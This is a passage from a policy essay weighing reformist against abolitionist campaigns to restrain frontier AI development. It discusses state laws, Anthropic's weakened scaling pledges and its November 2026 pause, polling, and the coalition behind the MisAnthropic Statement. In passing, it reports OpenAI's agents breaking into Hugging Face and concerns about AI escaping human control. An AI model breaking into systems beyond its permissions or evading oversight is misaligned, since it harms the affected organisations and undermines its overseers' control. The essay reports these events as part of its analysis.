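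Competition threatens these laws much less than it threatens a company's promise, because the company's American rivals have to obey the laws too. The greater threat is that Congress could override state rules, as the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have done in part. Amodei has since argued that any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

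SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. This limit matters for the argument about broken promises because a company can legally weaken its rules, though it cannot ignore them while they are in force or mislead the public about whether it is following them.

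### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, sorted safeguards into levels that rose with a model's abilities. The company wrote, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. It later made a public commitment, quoted by GovAI, not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

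In February 2026 Anthropic split its rules into two parts. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training and release | None without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | The company's own plans, with stricter measures recommended to the industry |
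| Effect of careless rivals | Anthropic could lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stricter measures |
| Protecting models from theft by governments | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended to the industry |
| Models that automate AI research | The company had to make a case that it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels | Recommended to the industry |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of public but non-binding safety goals |

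Anthropic would still delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. A highly capable model is one that can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in a field such as weapons or AI. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic promises to match them. Neither covers the situation most people worry about, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

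The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. GovAI concluded that the commitments had been conditional all along. In February Anthropic changed its starting point. It used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, and now it begins with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or far behind.

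Anthropic gave three reasons besides its argument that stopping alone would only let careless developers set the pace. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it lacked strong evidence when asking governments to act. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards it would eventually need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy. One of its board members described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

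Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks it considered unacceptable. They argued that a pause would have attracted attention and perhaps pushed governments to act, whereas a report admitting to high risk would not have the same effect. They also noted that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation than it had, and that it could still have made less demanding commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

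Even so, Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause while persuading itself that the added risk was small, or drop it and explain why, and they preferred the last. This is a good defence of the company's honesty in February, but it concedes something important to abolitionists by treating the promise as one Anthropic was never likely to keep once keeping it became expensive. Williams and Freund say they had already thought a pause unlikely.

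The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI changed its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So Anthropic's retreat cannot explain all the others, though it gives companies that modelled their frameworks on its policy an excuse to weaken theirs further. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy in April and May 2026.

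### What abolitionists have to show

On their main demand, abolitionists have nothing. No company paused after the 2023 letter, and no government has halted frontier development since.

Their most direct attempt at a law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed precursor traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress, but the president can veto the bill. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the new session.

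It would be unfair to conclude much from a three-month-old bill. SB 53 demanded much less, and it still passed only a year after an earlier bill failed. The 2023 letter is a better test because its supporters have had more than three years. In that time, the companies' statements have changed much more than their actions. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in July 2026 that the leading companies' statements in favour of slowing down all depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together. None of the statements specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

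The international agreement that MIRI wants is even further away. The closest thing to it is an arrangement between the White House and China for a hotline to report AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could be useful in a crisis and might be a first step towards inspections, but it doesn't limit AI development.

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order the company to suspend the model, citing national security. Neither camp can take much credit for the order. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Anthropic has since released a newer Fable model, so the order was a delay rather than a ban. Still, it took only a few days, and no voluntary commitment has ever worked so fast. For an abolitionist, it shows that a state can intervene when it wants to. It also shows what can move a state to act, which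 in this case was fear of foreign misuse more than fear of losing control of AI.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced two separate delays, which news reports often treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

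The other delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had put off the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei's two main reasons were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay might last longer if progress by January was not good enough. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

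This was a limited unilateral pause by a company that had argued in February that it could not commit to pausing alone. Amodei still rejected a general stop. But the release pause closely follows the logic of the old policy, since Anthropic had a model ready, found its safeguards inadequate and held the model back, nine months after it stopped promising to do so. Evidently a company can do much of what it promised even after breaking the promise, and it can also keep a promise on paper without ever acting on it.

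How much the delays matter depends on whether the concern is competition between companies or the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that putting off the pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Both can be right, because a company that starts training six weeks late loses six weeks of sales and perhaps its lead, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, so the later run is also better.

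Lifland expected more from a measure that sounds smaller, Anthropic's plan to experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. He estimated that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

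One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that secretly racing ahead after such a public statement would be outrageous enough for somebody to blow the whistle. The evaluators now inside the company might be able to settle the question by reporting whether the run was otherwise ready to start in November.

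It is harder to say who or what caused the pause. In the weeks before it, METR had published its assessment, voters had elected a Congress more inclined to regulate AI, and, on the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not safe. Over the same period Anthropic had its own reasons for caution. Rumours were circulating that its AI had found ways to defeat encryption, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company with such a model has good reason to guard its weights, with or without protests. Anthropic had also held back the first Mythos model for months earlier in the year, before most of this criticism.

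Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. One day's trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for being careful. It also means that the delay was a less costly signal than Amodei suggested.

Criticism probably did more to make Anthropic announce the pause and explain it at length than to make it hold the models back. Reformists can point out that the pause depended on safeguards they had spent years asking for, since a company without classifiers or a standard for them could not have found that its classifiers fell short. Abolitionists can say that Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slower pace in September and had slowed one of his own training runs by November. Neither claim is strong enough to show which group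 deserves the credit.

### Do weakened promises show that reform fails?

Abolitionists often argue that reform does not work because companies made pledges and then weakened them as competition grew. The record supports some versions of this conclusion but not others, depending on how strong the claim is and which kind of reform it covers.

Bayes' rule gives a way to check. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that voluntary reform works, meaning that companies' own pledges will hold well enough to reduce the danger noticeably. They then learn that the leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause. If voluntary reform works, this would be surprising, though possible, because even good policies need revising. Say the chance of seeing it is 0.2. If voluntary reform does not work, it is what one would expect, so say 0.7. The new probability that voluntary reform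 works is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 22%.

The drop from 50% to 22% is large, but it does not reach zero. These numbers are only illustrative, and changing them changes the result a good deal. The table shows the results for someone who starts out more hopeful and for someone who thinks sound policies often get rewritten. The last row applies the same evidence to whether binding law would work.

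| Claim and starting point | Prior | Chance of weakened pledges if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reform works | 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 22% |
| Voluntary reform works, hopeful starting point | 80% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 53% |
| Voluntary reform works, frequent revisions expected | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 42% |
| Binding law works | 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% |

Companies' retreat from their pledges barely affects the case for law, given their stated reason. Anthropic wrote that it could not keep strict rules while rivals ignored them. If that is true, pledges will weaken whether or not a law would work, so their weakening is little evidence about laws. A law also applies to the rivals, which removes the excuse. The last row drops slightly because companies that abandon their own promises may also fight legislation harder.

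Someone who thinks either route could work should therefore lose less confidence in reform as a whole than the broken promises seem to warrant. If we assume for simplicity that the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works falls from 75% to about 58%.

Together, the four companies also provide only a little more evidence than one would. They face the same rivals and read one another's policies, so one retreat makes the next more likely. Treating them as independent and multiplying the same likelihoods four times would wrongly cut the probability that voluntary reform works to under 1%.

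Anthropic's November pause should move the estimate back up somewhat. If a unilateral delay like this is twice as likely when voluntary reform works as when it doesn't, the estimate rises from 22% to about 36%. If the pause ends in January and the safeguards haven't improved, most of that increase should disappear.

The evidence on binding law is also mixed. Legislators have twice passed a weaker bill than the one they began with, and Anthropic's own draft would have made a dangerous model hard to block. These facts show that companies and governors can weaken a law before it passes. They provide less evidence about what happens afterwards, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. If a company weakens its framework under that law, complies with every requirement and keeps scaling, that will be evidence against disclosure laws. It would not show that a law with fixed safety standards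 must fail, because no American state has passed one.

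## How each stance affects a critic's credibility

Critics of AI companies can rarely force anyone to act, so their influence depends on whether people believe them. Company staff, machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the public look for different things in a critic, and a demand that impresses one group can put off another. But all of them are likely to stop trusting a critic who is found to have hidden their real aims.

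### Asking for less than you want

A few months after signing the 2023 statement on extinction, Connor Leahy accused much of the AI safety community of lying. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) described a line of reasoning they kept hearing. Someone thinks it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but decides that this is infeasible. They campaign for something more achievable and don't mention stopping, so that people will take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying even if every statement is true, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief.

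Leahy and Alfour's main example was support for responsible scaling policies. They thought many safety researchers praised these policies publicly while privately believing that a saner world would stop. As a result, people told Leahy and Alfour that they held a minority view and that the community evidently knew an acceptable way to continue. They wanted organisations such as Open Philanthropy to announce that all progress towards AGI should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying.

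The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum was that asking for part of what you want is ordinary politics. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they deny wanting $20. Another reader doubted that most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams believed the proposed announcement, and worried that Leahy and Alfour's standard would lead people to treat genuine disagreement as dishonesty.

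Both replies are fair, but the wage comparison is imperfect because listeners infer different things in the two settings. Few people who hear a campaigner ask for $15 will conclude that she thinks $20 would be a mistake. But a legislator who hears a safety researcher endorse a company's testing policy may well conclude that the researcher thinks any model that passes the tests is safe to build. A reformist who doesn't believe this can prevent the misunderstanding by saying so, as Holden Karnofsky did when he published his views on pausing alongside his support for responsible scaling policies.

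Company leaders are more exposed to the charge. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, who was testifying under oath, that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then asked about jobs, and Altman answered that question. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying at the same hearing, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. One reader of Leahy and Alfour's essay thought evasions like this were why many sceptics dismissed warnings about extinction as marketing.

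### Company staff

People who build AI models can tell when a critic has misunderstood the models. As Buck Shlegeris has argued, this favours reformists, because staff can assess their requests in detail and correct their mistakes. Critics who make accusations are less likely to be heard. One reply to Leahy and Alfour compared AI safety to tax reform, which people are more likely to get right if they discuss it civilly than if they accuse one another of killing everyone.

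Campaigners also get blamed for things they haven't said. A critic of PauseAI complained that its protesters called Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When asked for evidence, the critic found a video in which protesters chanted "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic "sucks". The critic admitted that they might have misremembered. Another reader thought the language was tame for a protest, which it was, though it probably didn't persuade Hassabis's employees.

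Some staff at frontier AI companies now want more than most reformists ask for. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Colleagues can't easily dismiss Zhao as someone who doesn't understand the technology. They probably care more about how well a critic knows the models than how much the critic demands, so they are most likely to believe a call for a halt when it comes from another colleague.

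### Machine-learning researchers

Most machine-learning researchers work outside the frontier companies, and many have never thought of their field as dangerous. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio told an interviewer how colleagues at Mila, his research institute in Montreal, had reacted to his change of mind about AI. He said most of them worried that talk of risks that sounded like science fiction would distract people from discrimination and other present harms. To recruit researchers like these, a critic has to convince them that the danger is real and that they can do useful technical work on it.

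Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, wanted AI to develop more slowly and thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. But he worried that campaigning for a pause would make the community resemble the environmental movement and lose the researchers it had attracted with an interesting technical problem. He thought a group whose members felt guilty about paying for ChatGPT would draw in different people, and asked whether hacker culture could have developed among people who were boycotting computers. He also feared that activists would turn against the most productive safety research, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power because it might make people feel better without solving the real problem.

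In response, one campaigner pointed out that environmentalists had also built broad coalitions, changed national laws and moved hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo replied that money would do less for alignment, where progress is harder to measure. Another campaigner said that climate activists who give up flying are more convincing because opponents cannot call them hypocrites. A third asked Ngo to mention his job at OpenAI next to his comment, which he did within an hour. People will often question the motives of reformists who work for the companies or hope to.

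Nobody seems to have measured whether demands for a halt have alienated researchers. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so a strong demand does not alienate everyone in the field, but both were already among the researchers most worried about AI.

Careless claims could damage a critic's credibility. PauseAI's website proposed that governments approve any training run above a certain size, and gave 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as an example. It also proposed banning models likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI, unless someone could guarantee their safety. One critic wrote that he could train a model with 1 billion parameters himself, and that many models had already passed 86% without doing any harm. A researcher who notices these problems may also discount claims by PauseAI that many experts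 accept.

Defenders of PauseAI replied that the website was probably out of date, and that the group essentially wanted to keep AI at its current level and regulate anything stronger. One of them had reviewed research on protests and found that nonviolent protests tend to be associated with the policy changes or votes that protesters want. He thought that if small errors on a website made protests backfire, the research would have shown it. But those studies mostly concern voters and policy, and a researcher reading a technical proposal is likely to be less forgiving of errors.

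### Policymakers

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argued that officials respond better to plain statements than the community expects. Soares described a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that," and went on to talk about superintelligence wiping people out.

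Soares thinks people become suspicious when a remedy is too mild for the danger, so a bill asking for annual reports looks "fishy" coming from someone who believes AI may kill everyone. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares concluded that neither man had understood SB 1047, the failed California bill, as a response to a threat of extinction. A friend who had helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admitted that the evidence did not settle their disagreement.

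Soares understates SB 1047 when he describes it as more or less a reporting requirement, since it would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Later events slightly support his friend's view, because the narrower SB 53 became law in 2025, but they don't show that frank talk about extinction would have hurt either bill. A critic can tell a senator that the risk is enormous, say that a disclosure law would not be enough, and still help to pass it. Soares recommends roughly this approach. He defines courage in terms of naming the real problem, and he suggests working with officials who disagree wherever interests overlap.

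He also offered evidence from the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most people would have predicted a worse response, but the group was small and chosen by the two of them, and most elected officials declined to comment. The endorsers did not necessarily want a halt either. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote R.P. Eddy, a former director on the White House National Security Council, who advised readers to "Demand the guardrails", which is also compatible with a reformist position.

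Several readers of Soares's essay agreed with parts of it. One disagreed with him on many questions but thought people should state their position without embarrassment, even if it is only that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot. In the same discussion, Soares wrote that he thought almost no one who had studied the issue considered the danger really small. Readers corrected him, and one cited a well-known sceptic who had reportedly put the risk at about 1%.

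Policymakers also ask who would gain from a proposal. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would benefit from rules that small ones could not afford to follow. According to Berkowitz, Sacks had already challenged OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to slow down on their own, and wrote that if they did nothing, their appeals would be either more of the same or an election-season trick. The accusation of regulatory capture does not fit a nonprofit that wants every company to stop, because it has no product to protect.

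However, opponents can attack a halt in other ways. After SB 1047 failed, one LessWrong commenter warned that opponents could accuse anyone who openly supported a pause of wanting to give away America's lead or bomb data centres, even if that person would settle for much less. The commenter thought basic reporting rules were much harder to argue against and still worth having. This risk is greatest for critics who need the votes of politicians committed to beating China.

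### The public

Polls are the best evidence on what the public wants, although both camps can find figures they like. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey that the Future of Life Institute published three days before its statement on superintelligence. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes the first probability-based poll in the table below, which recruited people at random. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most useful for comparing reform with a halt, because respondents had to choose between them.

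| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Superhuman AI should wait until proven safe and controllable, or never be developed | 64% |
| Same poll | Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 66% for standards, 21% for the ban |
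| Same poll | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| Same poll | Smarter-than-human AI should wait until its developers can show that they control it | 82% in favour, 8% against |
| Labow, 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, about 25% about right, 8% too slow |

The institute's 64% combines two different opinions, that superhuman AI should wait until it is proved safe and that it should never be developed. The poll asked separately about AI at the level of human experts, and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven controllable and safe, while 17% wanted nobody ever to develop it. It is also easy to agree that a frightening technology should be proved safe first, and the answers don't show what people would give up for that.

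Max Tegmark used the poll more loosely. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the statement, he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who chose the fastest option from 100%. But another 31% chose neither that option nor a prohibition, and some of them may have wanted a middle speed or had no opinion. The share who chose a prohibition was already a majority, so the exaggeration gained him little and gave opponents something to correct.

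The same poll found 73% in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and 64% in favour of an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. Many people evidently see reform and a halt as compatible, so a poll that asks about only one cannot show which they prefer.

In an AI Policy Institute poll, 63% of respondents supported a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% supported the same ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. This is the strongest polling evidence for reformists. But the standards option described rules that would stop AI from evading human control, and abolitionists think nobody knows how to write such rules. Some respondents may have chosen standards because they assumed the standards would work. The 82% who wanted companies to demonstrate control first endorsed something close to MIRI's position,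 expressed as a safety requirement. Respondents also came from opt-in online panels and were polled before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

Later polls also differ. Within about a week of each other in September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the bill to ban superintelligence, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The following month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These views are compatible, because a voter can oppose superintelligence and want other AI development to continue.

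*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which arguments persuade people. Among its 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest. An organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI came to nearly the opposite conclusion, and now thinks extinction should be at the centre of everything the group does. The organiser had hoped that people who joined because of other worries would later care about extinction, but when PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, nobody responded. Both conclusions could be right, because people may say that an argument about jobs moves them and still not turn up to a protest about it.

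*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the company Engagious ran in late July and August, in which focus group members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to both groups. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

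The two scripts also differed in other ways, and focus groups cannot show how common a reaction is. Still, participants supported the six proposed policies, such as incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, and conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". So reformists can win support from people who do not believe the worst predictions, whereas a halt is hard to justify without those predictions. But some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which is closer to MIRI's proposal than a national testing law is.

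None of the six policies was a halt. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to receive either a reform message or a halt message and then measured how much they trusted the speaker. The AI Policy Institute's poll measures which policy people prefer, not whether asking for the less popular one makes a critic less believable.

### After the companies asked for limits

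On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further on 30 November and proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it.

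Abolitionists had been saying something similar for years, often to audiences who thought it absurd. Calling for a halt too early may have hurt their credibility. One person who declined to sign the 2023 pause letter was at first glad it existed, but now considers that a mistake because opponents used the letter for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. That mockery is harder to sustain when company leaders ask for limits themselves.

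The demand has gained less acceptance than the warning behind it. Berkowitz still called Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a forced pause "the more extreme alternative" to the companies' proposals. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed global competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles even to a coordinated slowdown. One reply to Leahy and Alfour had called a total stop extreme because it would need lasting agreement between parties and governments, and force against violators. The companies' warnings help justify such a stop without making it easier to carry out.

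The companies may also have made a halt less attractive by proposing milder measures. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a ban was popular only when the alternative was no regulation. Someone who hears Amodei propose audits and waiting periods may decide that a halt is unnecessary. Abolitionists can reply that the companies have proposed such measures before and that Congress has passed none of them.

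It has also become harder for reformists to present themselves as moderates. In 2023 a critic who asked only for better tests could call this the middle position between a halt and doing nothing, but by December 2026 Altman was asking for more than that.

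## Coalitions within and across the two camps

Neither reformists nor abolitionists have enough supporters to change a company or pass a law alone, so they depend on allies whose main concern is something else. Their demands partly determine who those allies are. Encode could campaign alongside Anthropic for SB 53 because the bill left Anthropic free to keep building. A group that wants Anthropic to stop building can't ally with it this way, but it can work with people who would welcome a smaller industry.

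| Possible allies | What they share with reformists | What they share with abolitionists | What could split the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at frontier companies | An interest in measures their company could adopt soon | For some, a wish that everyone would slow down | A halt would end their employer's main business |
| Child-safety and consumer groups | A wish for rules on existing products | Distrust of the companies | They could get what they want while frontier training continues |
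| Artists, and workers who fear replacement | Little, apart from disclosure rules | A wish to stop or slow the technology | Payment or job protection might satisfy them |
| Politicians focused on China | Support for testing and for security against theft | An interest in limits that also bind China | Fear of giving up America's lead |
| Open-source developers and accelerationists | Dislike of secrecy | Dislike of a few companies holding so much power | They oppose most restrictions on building AI |

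In November 2026, several accelerationists signed a public statement alongside the president of MIRI. Accelerationists want people to build AI as fast as possible, which makes them the least likely allies for either camp.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety released the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that recursively self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public despite having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater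 good".

In a short introduction, the organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. They say they chose Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports more detailed charges from the Center for AI Safety, which objected that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage. The Center also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally, and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

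Some of these charges are better founded than others. Anthropic did drop the promises, but "quietly" is unfair, because it published the new policy with its reasons and the executive who led the revision defended it at length. The charge about investors concerns emphasis more than concealment, since Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The leaked draft bill is good evidence for the charge about lobbying.

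The word "self-serving" also lets people with opposite complaints sign the same document. A safety campaigner who wants a stricter law may think Anthropic's bill served the company by being too weak. An accelerationist who wants no law may think almost any AI regulation serves Anthropic, because smaller rivals would struggle to comply.

### Who signed

Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and the signers do hold very different views. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, three PauseAI leaders, and Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy of ControlAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, also signed, as did George Hotz, a programmer who runs his own AI company. Another signer is Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas that inspired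 much of the AI safety community.

Other signers have little to do with these disputes. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Lee Glashow (physics), the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and the Fields medallists Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School also signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild, child-safety campaigners and a former prime minister of Nepal. The Center for AI Safety called the signers a "rare coalition" in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the statement.

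Some signers compete with Anthropic or would gain if it lost influence. Igor Babuschkin, who helped found xAI, now runs River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing open models. He signed the statement about Anthropic four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These interests help explain why a statement about safety attracted people who aren't much worried about superintelligence, though they don't make the charges false.

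About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). That is far fewer than signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though the organisers had less than a week and their prominent signatories were just as varied.

Max Tegmark and David Krueger both signed the statement, although they also contributed to the safety index that has ranked Anthropic first in every edition. The two judgements are consistent, since the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. But a reader who sees only the statement could reasonably think that Anthropic is worse than OpenAI or xAI.

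Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, thinks Anthropic is worse in one respect. In *Anthropic delenda est*, whose title adapts a Roman senator's demand for the destruction of Carthage, she argues that Anthropic does the same harm as every company trying to build superintelligence. She says it has also persuaded people that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it, when nobody yet knows whether that is true. She calls it perhaps not the most evil AI company but "the most insidious". This applies the legitimation argument to a company's whole public identity instead of to a scorecard.

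Soares gave a different reason the day after the statement appeared. Writing as So8res, he said he wasn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and he didn't think Anthropic's leaders were doing so. A reformist could accept every step of this argument, because Soares was asking Anthropic to act on its own stated beliefs and his reasoning doesn't depend on MIRI's view of the odds.

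### What the breadth gained and cost

The statement's signers ask the public to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, and leave readers to decide whether that means selling shares, refusing a job there, cancelling a subscription or voting for someone who will regulate it. They make no request that the company could grant, such as restoring its pledge, accepting a particular audit, supporting a particular bill or ending model training.

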